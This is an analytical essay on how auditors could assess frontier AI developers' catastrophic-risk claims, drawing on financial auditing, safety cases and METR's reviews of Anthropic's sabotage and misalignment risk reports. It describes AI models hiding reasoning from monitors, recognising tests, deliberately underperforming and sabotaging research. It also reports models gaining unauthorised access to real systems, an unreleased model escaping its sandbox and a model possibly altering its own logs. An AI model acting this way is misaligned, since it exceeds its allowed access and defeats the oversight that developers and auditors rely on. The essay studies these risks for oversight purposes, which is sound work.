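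American privacy law developed in a similar way. Federal law did not require most websites to have a privacy policy, but once a company published one, the FTC could treat breaking it as a deceptive practice. The FTC brought an early case of this kind against the web hosting company GeoCities in 1998. It based two decades of enforcement on companies' own statements, including its orders against Facebook.

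The same history shows that companies can protect themselves by keeping their commitments vague. A promise to "conduct appropriate evaluations" gives an auditor almost nothing to test, while a developer that promises three named tests with a fixed threshold can fail in several ways, and so is at a disadvantage for being specific. Auditors could counter this by declining to treat vague commitments as criteria, as accounting rules would require, and by reporting which parts of a framework were too vague to check. The Illinois Act does not require either step, but it does require a description of the audit's methods, where auditors could explain both.

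A developer can also rewrite its framework. Illinois requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but does not require anyone's approval. If a model is about to cross a threshold, the company could raise the threshold, explain why and still comply. Journalists, customers and rival companies could see the change, and the developer could be liable if its explanation were materially misleading. Whether this deters the developer depends on how much those groups care about the change.

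Another defence is that fixed standards would go out of date. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 replaced one from 2013, and a nine-year interval is tolerable for rules about managing passwords and backups. But if a 2023 rule had named a particular test of biological knowledge, every new model might pass that test by now, and it would no longer separate the dangerous models from the rest. Developers see new capabilities before anyone else and can change their tests in weeks. A legislature or standards body that specified the tests would probably lock in whatever researchers were using that year, and might lead developers to neglect better ones.

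This is a good argument against writing test names and scores into law, but a less persuasive one for letting the developer define the objective too. SOC 2 avoids the problem by letting the company choose only the controls. An outside body could do the same for AI. For instance, it could require a developer to test each model with the tools and level of effort that a capable attacker would have, without naming the tests. In the invented case above, a compliance auditor with that extra criterion would have caught the missing web search, but not the unsupported 80% threshold. The minimum requirements in section 3(b) of the FRONTIER Act bill could work this way if the Under Secretary wrote them in enough detail.

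## Judging whether a model's catastrophic risk is acceptably low

To decide whether 80% is the right threshold on a test of biological skill, an assessor has to estimate the chance of an attack that has never happened. Financial auditors mostly deal with past events, such as shipments, invoices and payments, which leave records that are often held by someone outside the company. A frontier developer that claims a model's catastrophic risk is low can show an auditor test results, a description of its protections, and an argument that connects them to the claim. Cooley listed the need to support such judgements as one of three differences between AI audits and the older kinds.

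### From a threat to a remaining risk

Developers usually conclude that a model's catastrophic risk is acceptably low through a chain of reasoning. They name a threat and decide which capabilities a model would need to pose it. They test whether the model has those capabilities and whether it tends to use them. Then they judge how much risk remains after their mitigations. An auditor can check part of each step, but each step also includes expert opinion.

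A threat model describes who or what would cause the harm, and how. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three threats, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) lists as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. An auditor can compare such a list with the law and the company's framework, or with a broader list. Brundage and colleagues, for example, want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Anthropic claims in its report that its threat modelling is sufficient, but no record can prove that a company has thought of every threat. An auditor could ask specialists to look for missing threats, but would have to trust their judgement once they found no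 more.

The next step is to judge whether the model has the capability that would make the threat real. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. Given the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. An auditor can check that OpenAI applied the definition in its own framework and examine the tests behind the decision. But words such as "many" and "well-protected" leave room for judgement, and only experts on cyberattacks can say whether serious danger starts at this level or well below it. Anthropic's August report includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and an auditor can find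 out whether the company changed them before or after it saw the model's results.

Capability tests are the easiest part to audit. The auditor can rerun them, read the transcripts, and confirm that the company tested the right version of the model with suitable tools. A model that succeeds has the capability, but failure is harder to interpret because a more skilful user might have got a better result. Auditors can also run out of tests that are hard enough for very capable models. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did too well for METR to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend across earlier models and a small amount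 of information from Anthropic. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own over ten business days but relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

Testers assess what a model tends to do separately from what it can do. If the threat is a human attacker, they ask the model for dangerous help and record how often it refuses. If the threat is misalignment, they give the model chances to deceive its users or sabotage their work, and record whether it does. The auditor can inspect the scenarios and add new ones, but can only give an opinion on whether the model would behave the same way in real use, partly because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

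To check mitigations, an auditor can confirm that a filter is running, read its logs and try to get past it. A developer may count a missing protection in its risk assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters were off for these chats for eleven months, until April 2026, which led Anthropic to mark down its own February assessment. An auditor might have found this gap, without any knowledge of biology, by comparing the filter's logs with a full list of the places where staff and contractors used the models. But experts still have to judge how much a working filter reduces the chance that a patient, well-funded group succeeds.

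The last step is to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. An auditor can verify that each group did its part and saw accurate information. But deciding whether the risks have been "sufficiently" minimized requires a judgement about values as well as facts, and the auditor has no special authority to make it.

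### How uncertainty builds up along the chain

For a threat from misalignment, the chain can take the same form as the accountants' audit risk model:

risk = P(model is capable) × P(it tries, if capable) × P(protections fail, if it tries)

Suppose experts put these at 20%, 1% and 5%. The risk of a catastrophe is then 0.20 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Another group of experts, looking at the same tests, might reasonably choose figures three times as high, which would give 0.60 × 0.03 × 0.15 = 0.0027, or about 1 in 370. The two results differ by a factor of 27, even though neither group has made an error that an auditor could point to.

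The factors also affect each other. A model that can hide a dangerous goal from its testers may also be good at hiding its actions from monitoring software. If the protections fail against such a model half the time instead of 5% of the time, the first group's estimate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Financial auditors face the same problem when one dishonest manager controls several safeguards.

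The main claims in Anthropic's August report use words instead of numbers. The company argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. The term means undetected dangerous goals that a model has in most situations. The company considers its mitigations only "somewhat likely" to stop harm from such misalignment, so its argument depends largely on the claim that the misalignment is absent.

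Anthropic supports that claim with four arguments, none of which it rates as strongly as the conclusion. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models and "unlikely" given its tests of the new ones. It considers it "somewhat unlikely" given experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned models, and "somewhat unlikely" given the training methods it used. Together, the four arguments can support a stronger conclusion than any one of them if they could fail only for different reasons. But if a model could conceal its goals from all of Anthropic's tests, the tests of earlier models might have missed hidden goals too, and the first two arguments would fail together. An auditor can ask Anthropic why it thinks the arguments are independent, but the explanation will again rest mostly on expert opinion.

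### Safety cases

Other industries had to argue that dangerous systems were safe long before AI developers did. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators used safety cases widely. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that offshore operators submit safety cases to a regulator, and Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992. Each operator had to identify the major hazards of its own platform and explain how it controlled them, rather than show only that it had followed a list of rules.

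A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. An operator might claim that a gas leak will not kill the crew, because sensors will detect the leak within seconds, valves will cut off the gas, and the living quarters will withstand a fire long enough for everyone to evacuate. Test records and fire experiments would support these claims. The operator would also state its assumptions, such as how many people are on board. A reviewer can then challenge any part of the argument. For instance, if the valves have failed in 2% of inspections, the reviewer can ask what happens when one sticks open. The evidence is often strong because engineers have used the same kinds of valves and sensors for years and have counted their failures.

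A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, an aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review, published in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. They missed design flaws that put fuel close to very hot pipes. An AI developer that has already decided to release a model could make the same mistake, and a long, well-organised document might make the mistake harder to see.

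In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody designed. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* went further by introducing safety cases as part of the company's process, with reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and before release.

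A developer's safety case gives an independent auditor specific claims to test. Without one, the auditor would first have to work out from scattered test results and meeting notes why the developer thought the model was safe. A safety case doesn't replace the audit, though, because the developer writes it.

### METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report

A year earlier, Anthropic had published something close to a safety case, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* describes it as the first document of this kind from a model developer. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues examined whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might, on their own initiative, take actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

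The argument covered nine routes to disaster. A model might, for example, plant hidden weaknesses in software, corrupt the training data of future models, copy itself out of the company's control, or distort decisions inside a government. For each route, Anthropic listed the factors that made it unlikely. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

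METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks of work. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. It also gave the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm. For instance, Anthropic had to say whether it had trained the model in a way that would conceal an ability, and whether anyone had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test. METR then asked for more detail on five subjects.

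One of these requests exposed a mistake. METR asked how much training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working through a problem. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its notes while still having them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

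METR could not check other answers as thoroughly. It planned to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's responses to the checklist, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's account and the company's. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. Those estimates helped to rule out a sudden jump in ability.

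METR judged the reasoning and the information behind each claim separately. It found no critical issues, which it defined as issues severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. The table gives its ratings for the overall conclusion, the three general claims, and the two routes for which it wanted better information.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
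|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying Opus 4 adds very little catastrophic risk | Non-critical issue | Non-critical issue | Agree |
| Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
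| Targeted sabotage of safety research adds little risk | Sufficient | Non-critical issue | Agree |
| Poisoning the training data of future models adds little risk | Sufficient | Non-critical issue | Agree |

METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that a model with bad intentions would have to plan in writing, where monitors could catch it. METR replied that some misaligned behaviour might be "instinctual", learned so thoroughly in training that the model wouldn't need to write anything down. A model might also recognise a test without writing that down. METR therefore thought Anthropic had been too confident in its tests of the model's tendencies. It also thought Anthropic had not explained how difficult it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. That difficulty depends heavily on the company's internal precautions.

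Some of METR's smaller criticisms concerned what counts as evidence. Anthropic had cited how easily Opus 4 could be tricked with malicious instructions as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR thought this showed almost nothing about the model's abilities. It also noted that Opus 4 might manage hour-long software tasks with much more expensive methods, such as running it a thousand times and taking the most common answer. It suggested that Anthropic state which pieces of evidence were critical, so that readers would know which results would change the conclusion.

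In the end, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The dispute over hidden reasoning reduced its confidence slightly, but it considered the problem unlikely given its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4. METR did not attach a probability to its conclusion or use the accountants' categories of reasonable and limited assurance, so its review resembled a thorough peer review more than an audit opinion. The conclusion also depended on the model being fairly weak, a argument that becomes less convincing as models improve. Eight months later, METR could no longer use its hardest software tasks to establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities.

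### Reviews of later risk reports

METR continued to review Anthropic's reports in 2026. METR (2026) accepted that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. However, it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for a different threat.

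The newest review of the risk from misaligned models dates from October 2026. By then, Anthropic had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In the commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

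The October review was narrower than the one in 2025. The reviewers called it relatively lightweight and relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In 2025, METR's questions had led Anthropic to correct a fact about its own training. Reviewers who read only the finished report can find gaps in its argument, but they are much less likely to find factual errors.

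A reviewer can also accept the overall conclusion but doubt an important step in the reasoning. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### Accounting estimates and going concern

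Financial auditors also assess predictions. A bank's accounts, for example, include an allowance for loans that customers will fail to repay, and nobody knows the true figure when the auditor signs. The PCAOB's standard on accounting estimates, AS 2501, and its international counterpart, ISA 540, explain how to audit such numbers. The auditor can test how the company made the estimate, produce a separate estimate for comparison, or look at what happened between the date of the accounts and the end of the audit.

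Suppose a bank has made 10,000 loans of $200,000 each to small businesses. It expects 3% of the borrowers to default before the loans end, and expects to lose half the money each time:

expected loss = 10,000 × 3% × $200,000 × 50% = $30 million

The auditor tests the method, the data and the assumptions. To test the method, the auditor checks whether the formula suits these loans and the accounting rules, then repeats the calculation. To test the data, the auditor compares the balances and payment histories of a sample of loans with contracts and bank records, and checks that the list leaves no loans out. The auditor compares the assumptions, a 3% default rate and a 50% loss, with the bank's own history, results at similar banks and economic forecasts. If the bank expects unemployment to fall when most forecasters expect it to rise, it has to explain why. The auditor might conclude that any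 figure between $26 million and $38 million would be reasonable, and accept $30 million.

ISA 540 also requires the auditor to review how earlier estimates turned out, and the PCAOB requires a similar review of significant estimates to detect bias. Say the bank predicted 100 defaults last year and had 160. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance alone would rarely produce more than about 120. In practice defaults rise together in a recession, so the auditor has to find out whether the economy got worse or the bank was too optimistic. One bad year doesn't prove that the original estimate was unreasonable, but if the bank has guessed too low for four years running, the auditor has good grounds to challenge this year's assumptions.

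Auditors make a broader forecast when they consider whether a company is a "going concern", meaning that it can stay in business. In the United States, they evaluate whether there is substantial doubt that the company will survive for a year after the date of its accounts. They look at cash forecasts, debts about to fall due and lenders' promises of support. Under the standards, auditors are not responsible for predicting the future, and a company's later collapse does not in itself show that the audit was poor. Auditors often get this wrong. Studies of American bankruptcies have found many companies whose last audit report contained no warning, and most companies that receive a warning survive the following year. But researchers can count both kinds of error because thousands of companies go through these audits and some fail every year.

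These examples show that concern with the future does not alone make AI audits different. Auditors could use much of their approach to a loan estimate to assess a model's risk. They could check that the developer's method makes sense, that the test data are accurate and complete, and that the developer has considered evidence against its assumptions. They could also ask a second group of experts for their own estimate and report the range.

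The bank could learn more from one year of outcomes than an AI developer can, because it had 10,000 borrowers. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe this year, and a critic thinks the chance is 1 in 100. A year without a catastrophe would hardly favour either estimate, since the developer's gave that outcome a probability of 99.99% and the critic's gave it 99%. Even if the chance were 1 in 100 every year, ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of about 90%, and by then the developer would have replaced the model many times.

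Financial judgement is also weakest when it deals with rare events. Before the 2008 financial crisis, lenders and rating agencies relied heavily on large, accurate records, but these came from decades in which American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide, so they contained almost no information about such a fall. An auditor assessing a bank's exposure to a once-in-a-century crash faces a similar problem to one assessing a model's catastrophic risk. However, most figures in a set of accounts don't depend on events that rare, while a developer's claim about catastrophic risk depends almost entirely on them.

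### Incidents and forecasts as a partial record

Near misses provide some evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Airlines and nuclear operators study them because an accident usually requires several failures, and some of those failures happen separately much more often. A near miss can therefore improve the estimate of how likely one failure is, even if all of them have never happened together.

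Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The incidents were not catastrophic, but they showed that a model could break into real systems and that a barrier the company relied on could be missing without anyone noticing. Both facts are relevant to estimating a model's catastrophic risk.

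The search for the incidents also shows how hard it is to keep a full record. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff found that set later, while preparing material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and the search found no other incidents as serious. Unlike a bank, which knows when a borrower stops paying, a developer has to look for its incidents, so an auditor who sees a low count has to ask how thorough the search was. In its 2025 review, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers.

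Sampling real interactions also "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen", as Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI research nonprofit Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. A new model may be able to do something that no earlier model could, and records of earlier models' incidents would then be little help in judging the danger. A few weeks without incidents after release are reassuring about common failures, but a period without failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit is high when the period is short.

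Forecasts offer a more direct substitute for the bank's look back. METR also recommended that Anthropic make more predictions of how its models would perform before testing them. If a developer predicts before testing a new model that it has a 10% chance of passing each of 20 difficult tasks, the developer should expect about two passes. If the model passes six, the developer has probably underestimated it, because six or more passes would happen only about 1% of the time if the prediction were right and the tasks were independent. But a model that is good at one task is usually good at others, so an auditor would want to see such predictions for several models before drawing a firm conclusion.

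Developers already have some of the necessary data. During the 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR information on whether Opus 4's final score on a programming test matched what the company would have projected from early in training. An auditor could ask for such forecasts at every release, dated to prove the company made them in advance, and publish how accurate they were.

A good record of predicting test scores would make a developer's claims about capability more credible, and might justify more trust in its general judgement. It would be much weaker evidence for the developer's estimates of what a model will try to do, or of how often its protections will fail against a determined attacker. A developer can predict test scores very well and still get both estimates wrong, and the next set of scores would not reveal the error.

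## Auditing how a company uses its models internally

A developer estimates a model's risk to decide who may use it, and the first users are usually its own staff. Cooley listed the review of deployment decisions and the governance behind them as one of the ways AI audits differ from older kinds of audit. Financial auditors also look inside a company, but mostly because an internal failure could distort the accounts that outsiders read, whereas a company's internal use of an AI model can cause harm directly.

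### Why the audit covers unreleased models

A thief can copy a model as soon as the developer has trained it. An unreleased model may be a more attractive target than the version on sale because it is often more capable. A thief who runs a private copy also escapes the filters and monitoring that apply to customers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident whether or not the developer has released the model.

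The model can also do damage while it works for staff. Engineers may give it access that no customer could, letting it read the company's source code, run programs on its computing clusters and change other software. It may also be less safe than the version customers eventually get. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, says that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training. Two months earlier, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

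Developers also use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It said this trend could lead to a system that designs and develops its own successor, but that this had not happened and was not inevitable. If research speeds up, staff have less time to understand each model before the next, and a model with a hidden flaw could pass it on. Outsiders can measure only the models a company releases, so they may be late to notice that research has sped up.

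### What the rules require

The state laws define catastrophic risk broadly enough to include risks from internal use. The Illinois definition covers risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes it as virtually identical to the definitions in California and New York.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. A developer's framework must also describe how it reviews risks and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company. SB 53 does not define "extensively", so a developer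 might decide that a month of use by forty researchers does not count. Illinois requires similar summaries, and the auditor will have to check that the developer sent them.

The FRONTIER Act bill would go further by requiring every large developer's framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, even if that use is not extensive. The developer would send the federal government a summary of internal risks at least every three months, unless the Under Secretary agreed to a different schedule. For the very largest developers, section 5(b) would extend all of the IVO's work, including its assessments, monitoring, reports and recommended corrections, to internal use. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident or a substantial change in the company's operations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's internal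 use if that use posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

However, the public would learn little about a model that stays inside the company. The bill requires the developer to publish a report on each new model when it deploys the model, and defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. The quarterly summaries would be confidential. An outside reader would therefore depend mostly on the redacted reports from the compliance auditor and the IVO.

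### The audit of one decision

Suppose a developer trains a new coding model in February. On March 3 it gives the model to 400 engineers, who use it as an agent that reads the company's code, proposes changes and runs tests. An auditor arrives in September. Clause 4.2 of the company's framework lets the head of research approve limited research use without anyone else's approval, but clause 4.3 requires a safety committee to review the results of cyberattack and sabotage tests before any extensive use.

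The auditor first has to find the decision to use each model internally. A list of approvals would leave out any model that nobody approved, so the auditor starts from the computing records, which list every model that ran on the company's machines, and traces each one back to an approval. Financial auditors search for unrecorded debts the same way, by tracing payments back to the books. The table compares what the auditor finds in the records with what staff say six months later.

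| Question | Records made at the time | Explanation in September |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the use? | The head of research signed a ticket on March 2, but computing logs show 35 researchers using the model from February 20 | The earlier use was only testing |
| On what test results? | The test report is dated February 27; engineers received a version with two more days of training | The two versions were practically the same |
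| Under which clause? | The ticket cites clause 4.2, and the committee has no minutes for that month | The committee members all knew about it |
| With what permissions and monitoring? | The ticket allows the model to read code but not change it, and requires monitoring of every session; 12 automated accounts could change code, and the monitor recorded 45,600 of March's 48,000 sessions | Monitoring covered nearly everything |
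| Did anyone object? | On March 1 a security researcher wrote that the sabotage tests had given the model no tools | Managers discussed this and thought it minor |
| What changed afterwards? | On March 24 an engineer gave the model permission to start training runs, without a new ticket | It was a routine upgrade |

Some of the explanations may be true. If the developer reruns the February tests on the later version and gets the same scores, the auditor can treat the mismatch as a small deviation. The choice of clause is more serious, because use by 400 engineers is hard to describe as limited research, and citing the wrong clause let one person make a decision that belonged to a committee.

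Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must reduce the risks of a "High" model before deploying it, and those of a "Critical" model during development too, whether or not it plans to deploy it. The requirements for a "High" model that only staff use therefore depend largely on whether internal use counts as deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act, overlaps with the *Preparedness Framework*, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. An auditor needs to know which framework and which definition the decision-makers applied when they made the decision, because if they choose afterwards, they can pick whichever is more lenient.

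The monitor missed 2,400 of the 48,000 sessions, or 5%. The auditor doesn't need to sample sessions to find this, because both lists are digital and a program can match every entry. How serious the gap is depends on which sessions were missed. Brief outages scattered across the month would leave a fairly good picture of the model's behaviour. But if all the missing sessions came from the 12 accounts that could change code, nobody was monitoring the model where it could do the most harm.

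A record of the security researcher's objection, the committee's answer and any extra test would have made the approval easier to defend, though the objection does not show that the approval was wrong. In Illinois, the auditor will have another source of evidence because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process and give officers and directors a quarterly summary of the reports. The March 24 change probably matters most. A committee that had approved a model for reading code would not have considered what happens when the model can start training runs, and the engineer who added that permission may have seen it as a small convenience.

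### Why the records outweigh later explanations

ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, gives a similar example, treating minutes written at the time of a meeting as more reliable than a later oral account. The researcher who wrote the message on March 1 didn't know whether the model would cause trouble or which answers would help the staff pass the audit. By September, the staff know both, and knowing whether the model caused trouble affects what they remember having worried about in March.

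Records can also mislead, because a manager who expects an audit can write minutes describing a careful debate that never happened. Entries that a computer creates automatically, such as the time an account gained access, are therefore usually better evidence than written accounts. Internal AI use adds an unusual complication, because a model that can change the company's software may also be able to change the logs of what it did. The auditor should therefore prefer copies kept in a system the model could not write to.

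Later explanations still help the auditor interpret the records and find more. If a manager says the committee discussed the missing tools, the auditor can ask for the calendar entry, the draft agenda or the messages that followed, because a real discussion probably left some trace.

### Approvals in other audits

Much of this work would be familiar to an accountant who audits computer systems. To test change management, the auditor selects a sample from the system's own list of software changes and checks that somebody tested each change and that someone other than its author approved it before it went live. Access tests compare what each account can do with what its owner's manager authorised. These tests would have revealed the early use in February, the 12 accounts and the new permission in March, but not whether the sabotage tests were good enough.

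Financial auditors also look for management override, which is when someone senior uses their authority to bypass an otherwise effective control. The PCAOB's fraud standard, AS 2401, requires them to examine journal entries and adjustments for signs of override, review accounting estimates for bias, and consider the business purpose of significant unusual transactions. They therefore look at why a transaction took place as well as who approved it. If a company sells a building on December 30 and buys it back on January 4, the auditor will want to know why, even if the board approved both deals. A chief executive who tells staff to release a model before its tests finish is doing something similar to management override.

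Data protection impact assessments are closer still, because the organisation must complete them before it starts processing the data. Under the GDPR, an organisation with a data protection officer must seek that officer's advice on the assessment, and European regulators recommend that it record its reasons if it does not follow the advice. It must also review the assessment when the risk changes. An AI developer could adopt both practices for internal deployments. If the hypothetical developer had replied to the security researcher in writing and carried out a new review on March 24, it would have had far better answers to the last two questions in the table.

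Most of these tests check whether the right people gave an approval properly. An AI auditor must also judge whether the approval was reasonable when the criteria call for a judgement, as they do for an IVO, or when a framework allows a model to be used only once risks are "sufficiently" low. A strict compliance auditor must also judge whether the approval was reasonable if the stated reasons conflict with the evidence the decision-makers had.

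Suppose that in three of 50 sabotage tests, the model slipped a hidden flaw past human reviewers. If a committee then wrote "no evidence of sabotage capability", its own tests would contradict its conclusion, and an auditor could report this without judging how much risk is tolerable. Another committee might have recorded the three failures, limited the model to reading code and required a second person to review its proposals. A more cautious company might still have refused to approve the model's use, but the auditor could accept the decision as reasonable. The standard is whether competent people could have made this choice with the information they had, or should have asked for, on March 2. Auditors of accounting estimates do much the same when they accept any figure within a reasonable range.

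### METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic

Auditors can also study the combined effect of many internal uses. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR examined how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up the company's research. The work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

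METR saw far more at Anthropic than an outside researcher could. Its list of what it saw, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes benchmark scores for internal models, the computing power used in each area of training, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staffing data and employee surveys. But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

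METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

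When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a figure it called substantially uncertain. For example, if an index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, AI would account for about 8 of the extra 10 points. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, though it thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing over the next year.

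Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it had similarly said that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work and would instead let evaluators see it and report their conclusions. METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. The published estimate is useful mainly to people who trust METR, because the benchmark scores alone are compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling.

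METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements about its research. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

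The disputed wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. METR thought the July models had plausibly already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that the company appeared to have crossed it.

On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in its amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows either basis.

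A compliance auditor could not have determined in August whether Anthropic was above or below a factor of two, because the measurement error was much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. But the auditor could have compared the two versions and found that the public one left out a doubt relevant to a threshold. The auditor could also have examined how the company reached its estimate. METR (2026) had criticised the February risk report for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. People find it hard to judge how much faster a tool makes them, so an auditor should give more weight to records of completed work than to staff estimates.

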